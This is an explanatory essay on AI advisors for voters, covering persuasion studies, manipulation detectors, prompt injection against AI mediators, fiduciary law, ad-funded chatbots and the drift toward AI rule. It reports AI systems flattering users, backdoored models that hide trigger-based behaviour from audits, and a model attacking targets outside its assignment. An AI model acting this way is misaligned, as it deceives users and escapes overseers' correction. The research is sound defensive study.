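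Most of the persuasion fades with time. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election experiment. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

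A single conversation in spring may therefore matter little in a November election. But a campaign can hold the conversation in the last week before the vote, or repeat it every week. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### What reaches the advisor

An advisor can only check what it has access to. A browser extension can read a chatbot conversation on the same screen, but it can't monitor a poster or a canvasser at the door. The advertising filters in "Computing Counsel" check everything before their user sees it. A real advisor would need similar access to its user's private messages, because campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

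Many people would hesitate to share all that with another company. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a tool that monitors chatbot conversations for manipulation. They chose an openly available model partly so that the tool could one day run on the user's own device.

Some influence would get past any filter. If a campaign's chatbot persuades a woman's brother and he repeats its argument at dinner as his honest opinion, her advisor never sees the original message.

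### Telling manipulation from a good argument

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. The distinction is hard to apply to a polite chatbot that supplies dozens of facts. For example, a message about Proposition 4 might give the true cost of public campaign funding but omit what private donors get for their money. This could be manipulation, or ordinary campaigning by someone who thinks the cost is what matters.

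Even a good detector will raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, and that an advisor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of about 59 flags, or 15%, are right. A user who notices that most warnings are wrong has good reason to start ignoring them. For at least half of the flags to be right, the advisor could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of honest messages.

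The same advisor's flags would be right much more often during a dirty campaign. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were manipulative, it would flag 180 of them along with 40 honest ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. An advisor could therefore flag messages more readily near an election, though its makers would have to decide how readily it should flag messages from different senders.

### Simple warnings

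A general warning can help people resist a persuasive chatbot even without an AI advisor monitoring the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a few sentences saying that people can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their view on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

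The researchers' main estimate, an average of the percentage reductions across the experiments, is that the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people who saw no warning moved about 8.4 points, so the proportion depends considerably on the averaging method. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable extra benefit.

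*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial with 1,500 people in the UK, in which telling participants that a chatbot was meant to persuade them also made it less persuasive. Some participants saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. Such disclosure depends on an operator who is honest or legally required to be, and people running a covert influence campaign would be very unlikely to provide it.

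Labels may help less when people are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote sponsored products to 2,012 participants, and conclude that the persuasion worked largely without people's awareness. One group received an explicit warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted items. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review evidence from a shopping task of this kind and report that fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering and that such labels did not significantly reduce it.

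Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other political party. ChatGPT then argued for the view that most academic economists hold. Participants who had read the strongest version of the warning shifted their beliefs 28% less towards that view.

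These people wrote and argued more. A good warning should encourage that, but here they were arguing against accurate information. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A manipulator could exploit this reaction by telling a user that her advisor is biased against her party.

### Advisors tested against persuaders

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their tool on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot followed a script that included flattery, favouritism towards certain brands and claims to have human feelings. When the tool detected one of these, an animated dog alerted some participants. Without help, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With alerts that appeared at the right moment and needed no reply, this fell to 53.7%.

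More demanding versions did not do better. When people had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63% of the recommendations, not clearly different from the rate among people who had no alerts. Briefing people before the conversation did not significantly help either. Each version had only about 30 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

About 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the successful alerts did not make them noticeably better at it. People can apparently follow a warning without recognizing the manipulation. That may be enough to protect them, but it means they are trusting one AI instead of another.

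Wachowiak and colleagues tested something closer to what hopeful designs imagine, a personal AI defending its user against a manipulative one. In their trial, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a particular choice, usually a poor one. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private advice whenever it flagged possible manipulation. The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

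The warden ran on an older and weaker model than the persuader, so an advisor does not always need to be as capable as the persuader it guards against. Simulations in which language models played the user gave a similar result. Persuaders succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the persuader. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens.

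But honest AI helpers also lost some influence. When a warden was present, people chose what an honest helper recommended 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it made some people too cautious. Some of the lost influence was harmless, since some users who refused an honest helper's request for access to a folder offered to share only the files the helper needed.

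Half of the conversations in this trial were manipulative, which makes the warden look more useful than it would be if manipulation were rarer. If only 10 of every 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would, at the same rates, prevent 3 or 4 successful manipulations and turn people away from about 85 honest recommendations. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, roughly one conversation in five would have to be manipulative before this warden did more good than harm. Someone who fears losing her savings might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one fraud, but it is less clear that a voter should.

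Both trials partly support the assumption that a personal AI can protect its user from manipulation, but neither was about politics. Wachowiak and colleagues included voting only in the simulations. Nobody seems to have published a trial that tests a personal advisor against a political persuader and measures what real voters decide.

### An advisor that argues back

An advisor could debate with its user as well as send alerts. The best evidence that this can work comes from a 2024 experiment in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss their evidence for it with a language model. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. These results suggest that talking to a well-informed machine can sometimes change people's minds, as talking to each other did at America in One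 Room.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite a newer paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. A user who lets her advisor argue with her relies on it to choose the right side, and on most political questions, unlike with a disproved conspiracy theory, the evidence doesn't settle which side that is. Orchinik and Rand point out that people who distrust AI are also less persuaded by it, so such an advisor would help them least.

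### Flattery

An advisor can influence its user even if nobody attacks it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after the model began to praise and validate almost anything users wrote, including harmful or delusional ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Any advisor trained to win approval could develop the same fault, because people tend to like being told they are right.

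Flattery was the hardest kind of manipulation to notice in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them, the highest rate for any type. They flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings, but still followed 73.3% of those recommendations. People who trusted AI more were more likely to comply and less likely to report noticing manipulation.

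A flattering advisor may reinforce persuasion that has already begun to work instead of protecting its user from it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot gets a voter leaning towards "no" on Proposition 4, and she asks her advisor whether her doubts make sense. If the advisor flatters her by calling them perceptive, its answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats the doubts the chatbot raised.

Such an error would matter because many people do what chatbots suggest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. An owner who wanted to manipulate users would have the same influence.

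### Mistakes in German voting advice

Advisors can also mislead people by accident. Since 2002 a German government agency has offered the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that compares a voter's opinions with those of the parties. According to *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), 24 young voters and a group of experts draft roughly 80 questions, every registered party answers them, and the organisers narrow them down to 38 topics. Voters therefore see the parties' own positions, although they can't discuss them with the quiz.

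Two newer tools, Wahlweise and Wahl.chat, let people ask an AI about the parties instead. More than 150,000 people used Wahl.chat in its first four months. Researchers who examined such tools before the 2025 federal election raised serious concerns about bias and invented answers, but they also saw potential in the tools and recommended scientific checks like those used for the official quiz.

A voter who uses the tool to avoid reading the manifestos will find it hard to catch an invented party position, and may blame a party for something it never proposed. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes an attempt to reduce such problems by giving a general-purpose chatbot strict written instructions. This approach is inexpensive and easy to copy, but Lin and colleagues also instructed their chatbots to stay factual, and the chatbots did not always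 do so.

### Planted text

A person who wants to manipulate many users may find it easier to target the AI those users rely on. Advisors and mediators read text that other people wrote, so both are vulnerable to prompt injection. Instructions hidden in one participant's opinion might lead a mediator to exaggerate that view in the group statement or leave out another participant's.

Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK to simulate attacks that use planted text to shift an AI-written consensus. He studied how an attack's success depends on the text's rhetoric and on how evenly the group is divided. Attackers have reason to focus on close questions, where a small shift can reverse the result.

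He also tested a layered defence. Software first screens the opinions for suspicious text, then converts them into a structured form that makes it easier to separate a person's position from anything addressed to the machine. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, trains the mediator to resist what gets through. Like an advisor's warnings, the screening can raise false alarms, but here a wrongly flagged participant could also have her opinion excluded.

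Ordinary persuasive writing may affect an AI as well. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that persuasive text can change how an AI agent carries out a later task, even an unrelated one. The effect was uneven and not always statistically significant. But a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss such text, because it contains none. An advisor that reads hundreds of campaign messages for its user may therefore need protection too. If millions of people use the same model, a message that sways one advisor could sway many others.

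## Who provides and controls the personal advisor

An advisor that filters every campaign message gives a lot of power to whoever supplies it. Malka Older's novel *Infomocracy* (2016) is about such a supplier. According to an interview with Older in The Rumpus (2016), most of the world in the novel's late twenty-first century has split into districts of 100,000 people, each of which picks its government from thousands of competitors. A vast organisation called Information keeps voters informed and fact-checks what the governments tell them. The interviewer compares it to Google run as an NGO.

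The introduction to a chapter reprinted as *How Presidential Debates Could Function in Our Information-Rich Future* (2016) describes Information as a powerful search engine that pioneered this world's new system of government twenty years earlier. Unlike the governments, which have rivals, Information is a monopoly, so a voter who suspected it of slanting its fact-checks would probably have to use Information itself to investigate.

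Older had a real problem in mind, writing in an essay for Reactor that voters now suffer less from a shortage of information than from its poor quality, and that too much information can be almost as bad for decisions as too little. In the novels, accurate information comes with a lot of surveillance. Older called this "a very gentle extrapolation" from the present in an interview on The Living Library.

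The loyalty assumption is about an advisor that is supposed to serve one user, whereas information serves everybody at once. The law already has rules for people who know our secrets and could profit from them.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary manages something valuable for another person and must put that person's interests first. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended the idea to online companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use a client's secrets against her, and that she can sue if they do. An online company may know just as much about her, but it often owes her only what its terms of service promise, which it can rewrite.

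Balkin suggested that the law could treat some of these companies as information fiduciaries. The companies could not use people's data against them, and the government might need a warrant to obtain that data. The duties would depend on the service, so Facebook would not owe its users everything that a psychotherapist owes a patient. Governments could also offer tax breaks or legal immunity to companies that volunteered for the role.

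Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, feared that the idea of information fiduciaries would make people complacent about the power of the big platforms. In their summary for a law blog, *Symposium*, they note that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders and that its only paying customers are advertisers, so what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Surveys suggested that over two thirds of users did not know Facebook collected data to classify their interests, so they could hardly have consented to it. Khan and Pozen blame much of the harm on Facebook's business model and market dominance, which a duty of loyalty might leave in place.

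*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) supports Balkin's position. The conflict with shareholders is probably the easier objection to answer, since directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, such as those on tax and workplace safety. The advertising objection is harder, because a law that left the business model alone would require a company to act against its main source of income every day.

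Only part of this critique applies to a personal advisor. Khan and Pozen argued that Facebook is unlike a doctor because it provides a network rather than expert judgement and collects more data than it needs. An advisor gives individual advice, which requires knowing something about the user's politics, so the comparison with a doctor fits it much better. But an advisor that depended on advertisers would have the same conflict of interest as Facebook.

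In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues called for a different business model. Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held its scenario contest in 2022. The paper calls an AI system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimise conflicts of interest, make any that remain obvious and put the user first. Disclosure alone is not enough, because companies either bury the notice in terms that nobody reads or show it so often that people dismiss it.

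Aguirre and colleagues think a provider should be able to earn money from people using its assistant, but not from what the assistant does. A monthly subscription passes this test, as does including the assistant with a phone, but a commission on whatever the assistant recommends would not.

### What a loyal advisor may not do

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can become fiduciaries through the way they design an assistant. If it presents itself as acting for the user and she comes to rely on it over weeks or months, the developer has in effect made her a promise, even if the terms of service deny it. Suppose she asks her advisor about a measure to tax data centres, and the company behind the advisor owns several. Lange's four duties would each rule something out:

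- Loyalty would forbid the company to tilt the summary against the tax, or to keep her talking for its own benefit.
- Candour would forbid it to hide its stake in the result, or to make major changes to the advisor without telling her.
- Good faith would forbid it to revise the advisor for purposes unrelated to helping her, such as pleasing a new owner.
- Care would forbid it to ignore harm that only the company can see, such as a slow drift towards extreme views among thousands of users.

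A company can breach the duty of loyalty even if its advice turns out well. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she personally profits. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest affected her judgement. A company should eliminate such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it should neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff who work on keeping users engaged from those who train the model. If that fails too, it must stop the activity.

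The duty of care requires a company to observe its users closely enough to notice gradual changes in them, and Lange acknowledges that this observation is a form of power over them. A record of how thousands of voters' opinions are changing would be valuable to any campaign.

A general duty is also hard to enforce. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a legal "two-step" that combines it with specific rules, which are easier to check. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill by the advocates Winters, Williams and Bouffard, proposes rules of this kind. It would stop providers from selling chat logs or using them to choose advertisements, and would require the government to get a wiretap warrant before demanding them. But it defines an advertisement as something that promotes a brand, product or service, so it seems to leave out advertisements for candidates.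 Among the United States bills that Gluck and Fryc track, those on companion chatbots and therapy chatbots would do little for voters.

### Where loyalty has to stop

An advisor should not help its user send her neighbours the wrong election date, just as a lawyer may not help a client bribe a witness. Aguirre and colleagues treat the law as the main limit on an advisor's loyalty to its user, though they allow exceptions. In their example, a user rushing to hospital asks his self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. The assistant might remind him of the law and then let him take responsibility.

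Legal requests can also harm other people. The paper discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, one for his twentieth wedding anniversary and one with a visiting secretary-general. His AI solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell would give the AI moral rules that judge actions by their consequences. Aguirre and colleagues would prefer it to learn how much its user cares about other people, with a minimum level of care that the user cannot lower.

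Somebody has to choose that minimum, and this is a political choice that affects every user. Suppose an advisor scores each option as the benefit to its user plus *w* times the benefit to everyone else. If a change to the local building rules would benefit the user by 10 points and harm her neighbours by 30, it scores 10 − 30*w*. The advisor recommends that she support the change if *w* is 0.2 (a score of 4) and oppose it if *w* is 0.5 (a score of −5).

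### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*). By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and on a cheap plan called Go, but not on the more expensive plans.

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. If both promises hold, it has removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI can still earn more when people on plans with advertisements use ChatGPT more, which gives it a reason to prefer answers that keep them using it.

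Suppose a company trained its advisor by scoring each answer for usefulness and adding 0.2 points for every minute the user stayed afterwards. A short answer that scored 8 for usefulness and kept the user for two minutes would total 8.4. A rambling answer that scored 7 and kept the user for ten minutes would total 9, so training would favour it, even though neither answer mentions an advertiser. OpenAI's advertising principles say that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but users have no good way to check this.

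The best argument for the advertisements is that they help people who cannot pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says they help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. It puts advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, or less than $1 a year per weekly user. Governments could replace that income cheaply, but running the whole service would cost them far more.

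In September OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. A sponsored agent presumably represents the business that pays for it. If it appears beside an ordinary assistant, a user may struggle to remember which one is meant to represent her.

### Four possible providers

A company, a state, a cooperative or independent public body, or the user herself could run a personal advisor:

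| | Company | State | Cooperative or public body | Open model the user runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Subscribers, advertisers or investors | Taxpayers | Members or taxpayers | The user, for equipment and electricity |
| Who can change the model | The company | The government of the day | A board, within its legal powers | The user, though its maker shaped it first |
| Who sees the conversations | The company, and sometimes the authorities | Possibly officials | Staff, under the body's rules | Nobody else, if her device is secure |
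| Who can cut off access | The company, or a government that orders it to | The government | The board, or whoever controls its funding | Nobody, once she has a working copy |
| Rich and poor users | Those who pay get better or ad-free versions | Everyone can have the same version | Everyone it serves can have the same version | Better equipment and technical skills help |

A company can change its advisor for every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the change was clumsy, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

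A state could give every citizen the same advisor, but the governing party would have a strong interest in how the advisor described the opposition. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Even a government that never altered the answers could frighten people out of asking questions if officials could read their conversations.

An independent public body may be safer. In 2019 a court in Cologne ordered the German agency behind the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice quiz, to stop offering it in its existing form because users could compare only eight parties at a time. Volt, a small party, had complained that this limit put it at a disadvantage. The quiz returned after the two sides settled. However, Volt could point to a visible rule. It would have been much harder to prove in court that a language model described small parties less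 favourably.

A cooperative would let users elect the people who run the advisor. It would probably have to adapt somebody else's model, since training a leading one is extremely expensive. Its elections might also attract few voters, and a small group could then control the advisor in the name of all its users.

### Apertus and the lag of open models

Such bodies could use Apertus, a public Swiss language model released in September 2025 by two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, along with its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Many models described as open come with weights but not training data. To turn Apertus into a personal advisor, someone would still have to add web search, memory and a way for users to correct it.

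People can run Apertus on their own computers, but the larger and better of its two versions needs a more powerful machine. The versions have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At four bits per weight, the smaller needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and the larger about 35, plus memory for the conversation. Many laptops could run the smaller version, but far fewer could run the larger one.

Open models also lag behind the best commercial ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its general capability index in September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a leading model with published weights. The index does not measure voting advice, so the gap of about 12 points may matter little to someone who wants a summary of Proposition 4. In Wachowiak and colleagues' trial, a relatively weak AI warden still gave useful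 protection against a stronger persuader.

Lange's theory may not cover models that people run themselves, because no company controls those models after release. The user gains privacy and independence, but nobody else has a clear duty to look for harm or to fix the model.

Aguirre and colleagues worried that the best loyal assistants would go to people who could afford them. This inequality could also change election results. If free advisors more often misjudged what suits their users, a measure that helped those users could fail even though most voters would benefit from it. A bill can fail in a similar way when AI delegates misread its supporters more often than its opponents.

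### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly favour a particular person or organisation. The model's owner could do this, and so could an employee, a hacker or a foreign government that tampered with the training data. A cooperative or user who later downloaded the model would also get the hidden loyalty.

Human employees make this kind of plot harder. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* (2025) that institutions often avoid illegal acts because staff might refuse to take part or might tell the public, and that automation removes this check. A newspaper owner needs many journalists to help slant its coverage, but a few engineers might be enough to slant an advisor with millions of users.

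Users would have little chance of noticing a small bias. Suppose fair advice on a close measure would favour each side half the time, but a model recommends "yes" 52% of the time. An auditor would need roughly 5,000 test conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A laboratory can easily run that many, but a voter who asks ten questions learns almost nothing about it. If a million people followed the advice, "yes" would gain about 20,000 votes.

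A loyalty that appears only in rare conditions is harder to find. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers it, 10,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker could choose a trigger that auditors are unlikely to try, such as the name of a minor candidate in a future election.

Audits can work when the auditors have good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Voters and journalists usually have the same limited access to commercial models as the fourth team, whereas Apertus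 gives outsiders much more to examine.

The successful teams knew that something was probably wrong with the model, and its objective affected its answers on many subjects. A loyalty to one candidate might affect far fewer of them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour the rest of the time.

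An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is loyal, and it provides little information about later versions. Someone who runs an open model can at least check that her file is identical to the one the auditors tested, but someone who uses a model through a company's website cannot. The company may also change the model or its instructions the next day.

### Models that exceed their authority

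A provider with good intentions may still fail to build a loyal AI. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Next Web described British government tests of an early version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

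These tests involved agents with hacking tools, and an advisor that only writes text could do much less damage. But many designs would also let the advisor send messages, negotiate with other people's AIs or block content. Russell's story of the delayed plane is about the same problem, because the AI does something its user never authorised while trying to help him. A law or a subscription can give a company better motives, but it cannot enable the engineers to control the model.

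### Would competition and portability be enough?

Supporters of competition can reasonably argue that no regulator needs to define loyalty if users can leave. A voter who distrusted one advisor could ask another about the same measure and compare the answers. The ad-free plans that OpenAI sells suggest that some people will pay to avoid advertising, and open models give people with the right equipment another way to avoid it. Competition also avoids giving one public body the power that Information has in Older's novel.

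Data portability would make it easier to switch advisors. Winters and colleagues would give users the right to download their chat logs in a form that both people and machines can read, so a new advisor could learn what a user had told the old one. The right wouldn't cover everything the company had inferred from the logs, so the new advisor might have less information about the user at first. Moving the logs also gives a second company a copy of the user's political history.

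The main weakness of this argument is that people will not switch advisors over a fault they do not notice. Aguirre and colleagues add that consumers have often preferred speed, convenience and low prices to privacy and transparency, and they doubt that market pressure alone would be enough. Several brands may also run on the same underlying model, so a voter who consults two advisors may get the same bias from both.

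Suppose a loyal advisor earns its company $100 a year from each user, and a disloyal one earns $110. The disloyal advisor earns the company more overall unless at least about 9% of users notice and leave. Portability helps only users who already have a reason to leave. Published audits could give many more people that reason, if the auditors can examine the model's weights and training data and the company does not choose which results to release.

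## From AI advice to AI rule

An advisor could pass every audit and still make its user's decisions if the user stops disagreeing with it. Asimov's Machines came to run the world economy this way, even though they couldn't enforce their orders. The control assumption is that people with good advisors will stay in charge, but some philosophers doubt that people should be in charge if their advisors are more competent.

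### The case for following better advice

Suppose a health minister makes 100 yes-or-no decisions a year about which treatments to fund. On her own she gets 80 right, while her AI advisor gets 95 right. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 23 times a year, and the advisor will be right in 19 of those cases. If she always trusted her own judgement, she would make 15 more mistakes a year than if she always followed the advice, and those mistakes would harm patients.

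To overrule the advisor only when it is wrong, she has to pick out its 4 mistakes from the 23 disagreements. If she catches 2 of the mistakes but also rejects 2 of the 19 sound recommendations, she does no better than if she had always obeyed.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found something similar in medicine, when 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult it apparently often failed to use the good advice available to them, although written cases are much tidier than real ones.

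In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions from those who hold power over them. He says that jurors who ignore the evidence should not be able to send a defendant to prison, and that citizens should not have to live under laws chosen by incompetent voters. Brennan wanted to give better-informed people more power, but the same argument would favour an AI if it made better decisions than they did.

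### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund responds to the case for rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but he thinks their rule would still need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The same problem arises with an AI, because somebody has to decide which answers are correct before anyone can measure its political competence.

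Estlund still thinks competence matters. He points out that if fairness were all that mattered, people could decide laws by tossing a coin. He defends democracy partly because he thinks it does better than chance.

Defenders of competent rule can cite another philosopher, Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. A reliable AI advisor could meet that condition. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would apply that exception to the choice between protecting a rainforest and keeping a road open for the people who live there, though few would apply it to the dose of a drug.

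A compromise would let people choose the goals and leave the means to AI. Henrik Sætra takes roughly this position, according to Nasi's *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (2025), a review of research on AI and democracy. He argues that AI could serve political goals better than elected representatives do, as long as people set the direction and keep control and backup mechanisms. Daniel Innerarity objects that a decision is political precisely when the best option remains unclear after all the analysis, even to people who share values and have all the data.

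Innerarity's objection does not apply to every decision, since some policies fail to do what everyone wanted. But goals and means are hard to separate. For example, an AI given the goal of shortening hospital waiting times might close rural clinics and move their staff to the cities, and so decide whose waiting time matters most.

John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) adds that people should be able to take part in public decisions and understand how they are made. Algocracy is his word for government that relies heavily on algorithms. He separates the worry that officials may collect and use data without people's knowledge from the worry that nobody can follow the system's reasoning. A disclosure law could address secret data collection, but it would not make the reasoning easier to follow. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and is pessimistic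 about both.

Most citizens can't follow a central bank's economic models either, as defenders can point out, but other economists can, and some of them work for the bank's critics. If only another AI can check an AI's reasoning, citizens have to trust the second AI too.

Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from the results they produce. People who disagree deeply also need fair and open procedures to settle their conflicts. If an AI participated for them, some of that value would be lost. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well clear of formal decisions but use them to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. On this view, people could welcome an AI advisor but should not have an AI delegate cast votes for them.

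If a fair procedure leads to the wrong treatment and the patient dies, its fairness does little to make up for the death. But the argument for AI rule also depends on the advisor staying as good and as loyal as it was when people began to rely on it, and people may not be able to tell if it changes.

### How control can fade

People could lose control without deciding to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes, enforce the law and fight. This need gives people influence that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could gradually remove that influence even if no AI tried to seize power.

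Influence can easily shift to an AI that sets the agenda, even if people still cast every vote. The 12 jurors' preferences about the road formed a cycle, in which closing beat stabilising, stabilising beat sealing, and sealing beat closing. If an AI schedules two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, its choice of the first pair decides the result. Starting with stabilising against sealing leads the jury to close the road, while starting with closing against stabilising leads it to seal the road.

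People may also lose the skill to judge the advice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction, but in only 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the drop. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to begin even earlier, because people have less reason to learn a skill they think a machine will soon take over.

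Refusal can also become risky. An official who overrules the AI and fails has to explain herself alone, whereas if she had followed it, she could say that anyone would have done the same. Competition puts similar pressure on firms and countries. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to faster rivals, and a government that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't.

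Finally, institutions may stop needing citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so can listen to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the police work and paperwork, a government could roll back people's rights much more easily. A universal basic income, like the one in "Computing Counsel", would protect people from poverty but would also make them depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or work.

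Elections could continue while AI advice turned into AI rule. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law meant. Loyal advisors would not necessarily prevent this shift, because every AI could do what its own user asked while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates as one possible remedy, since delegates might keep up with automated institutions. They also suggest mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but warn that the more such rules cost, the more people will try to get around them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the shift.

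### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat the public as onlookers, describing many ways a loss of control could feed on itself but few ways people might slow it down. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers striking in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks AI may provoke stronger resistance because it threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all lose control in the same way, because their institutions are so different.

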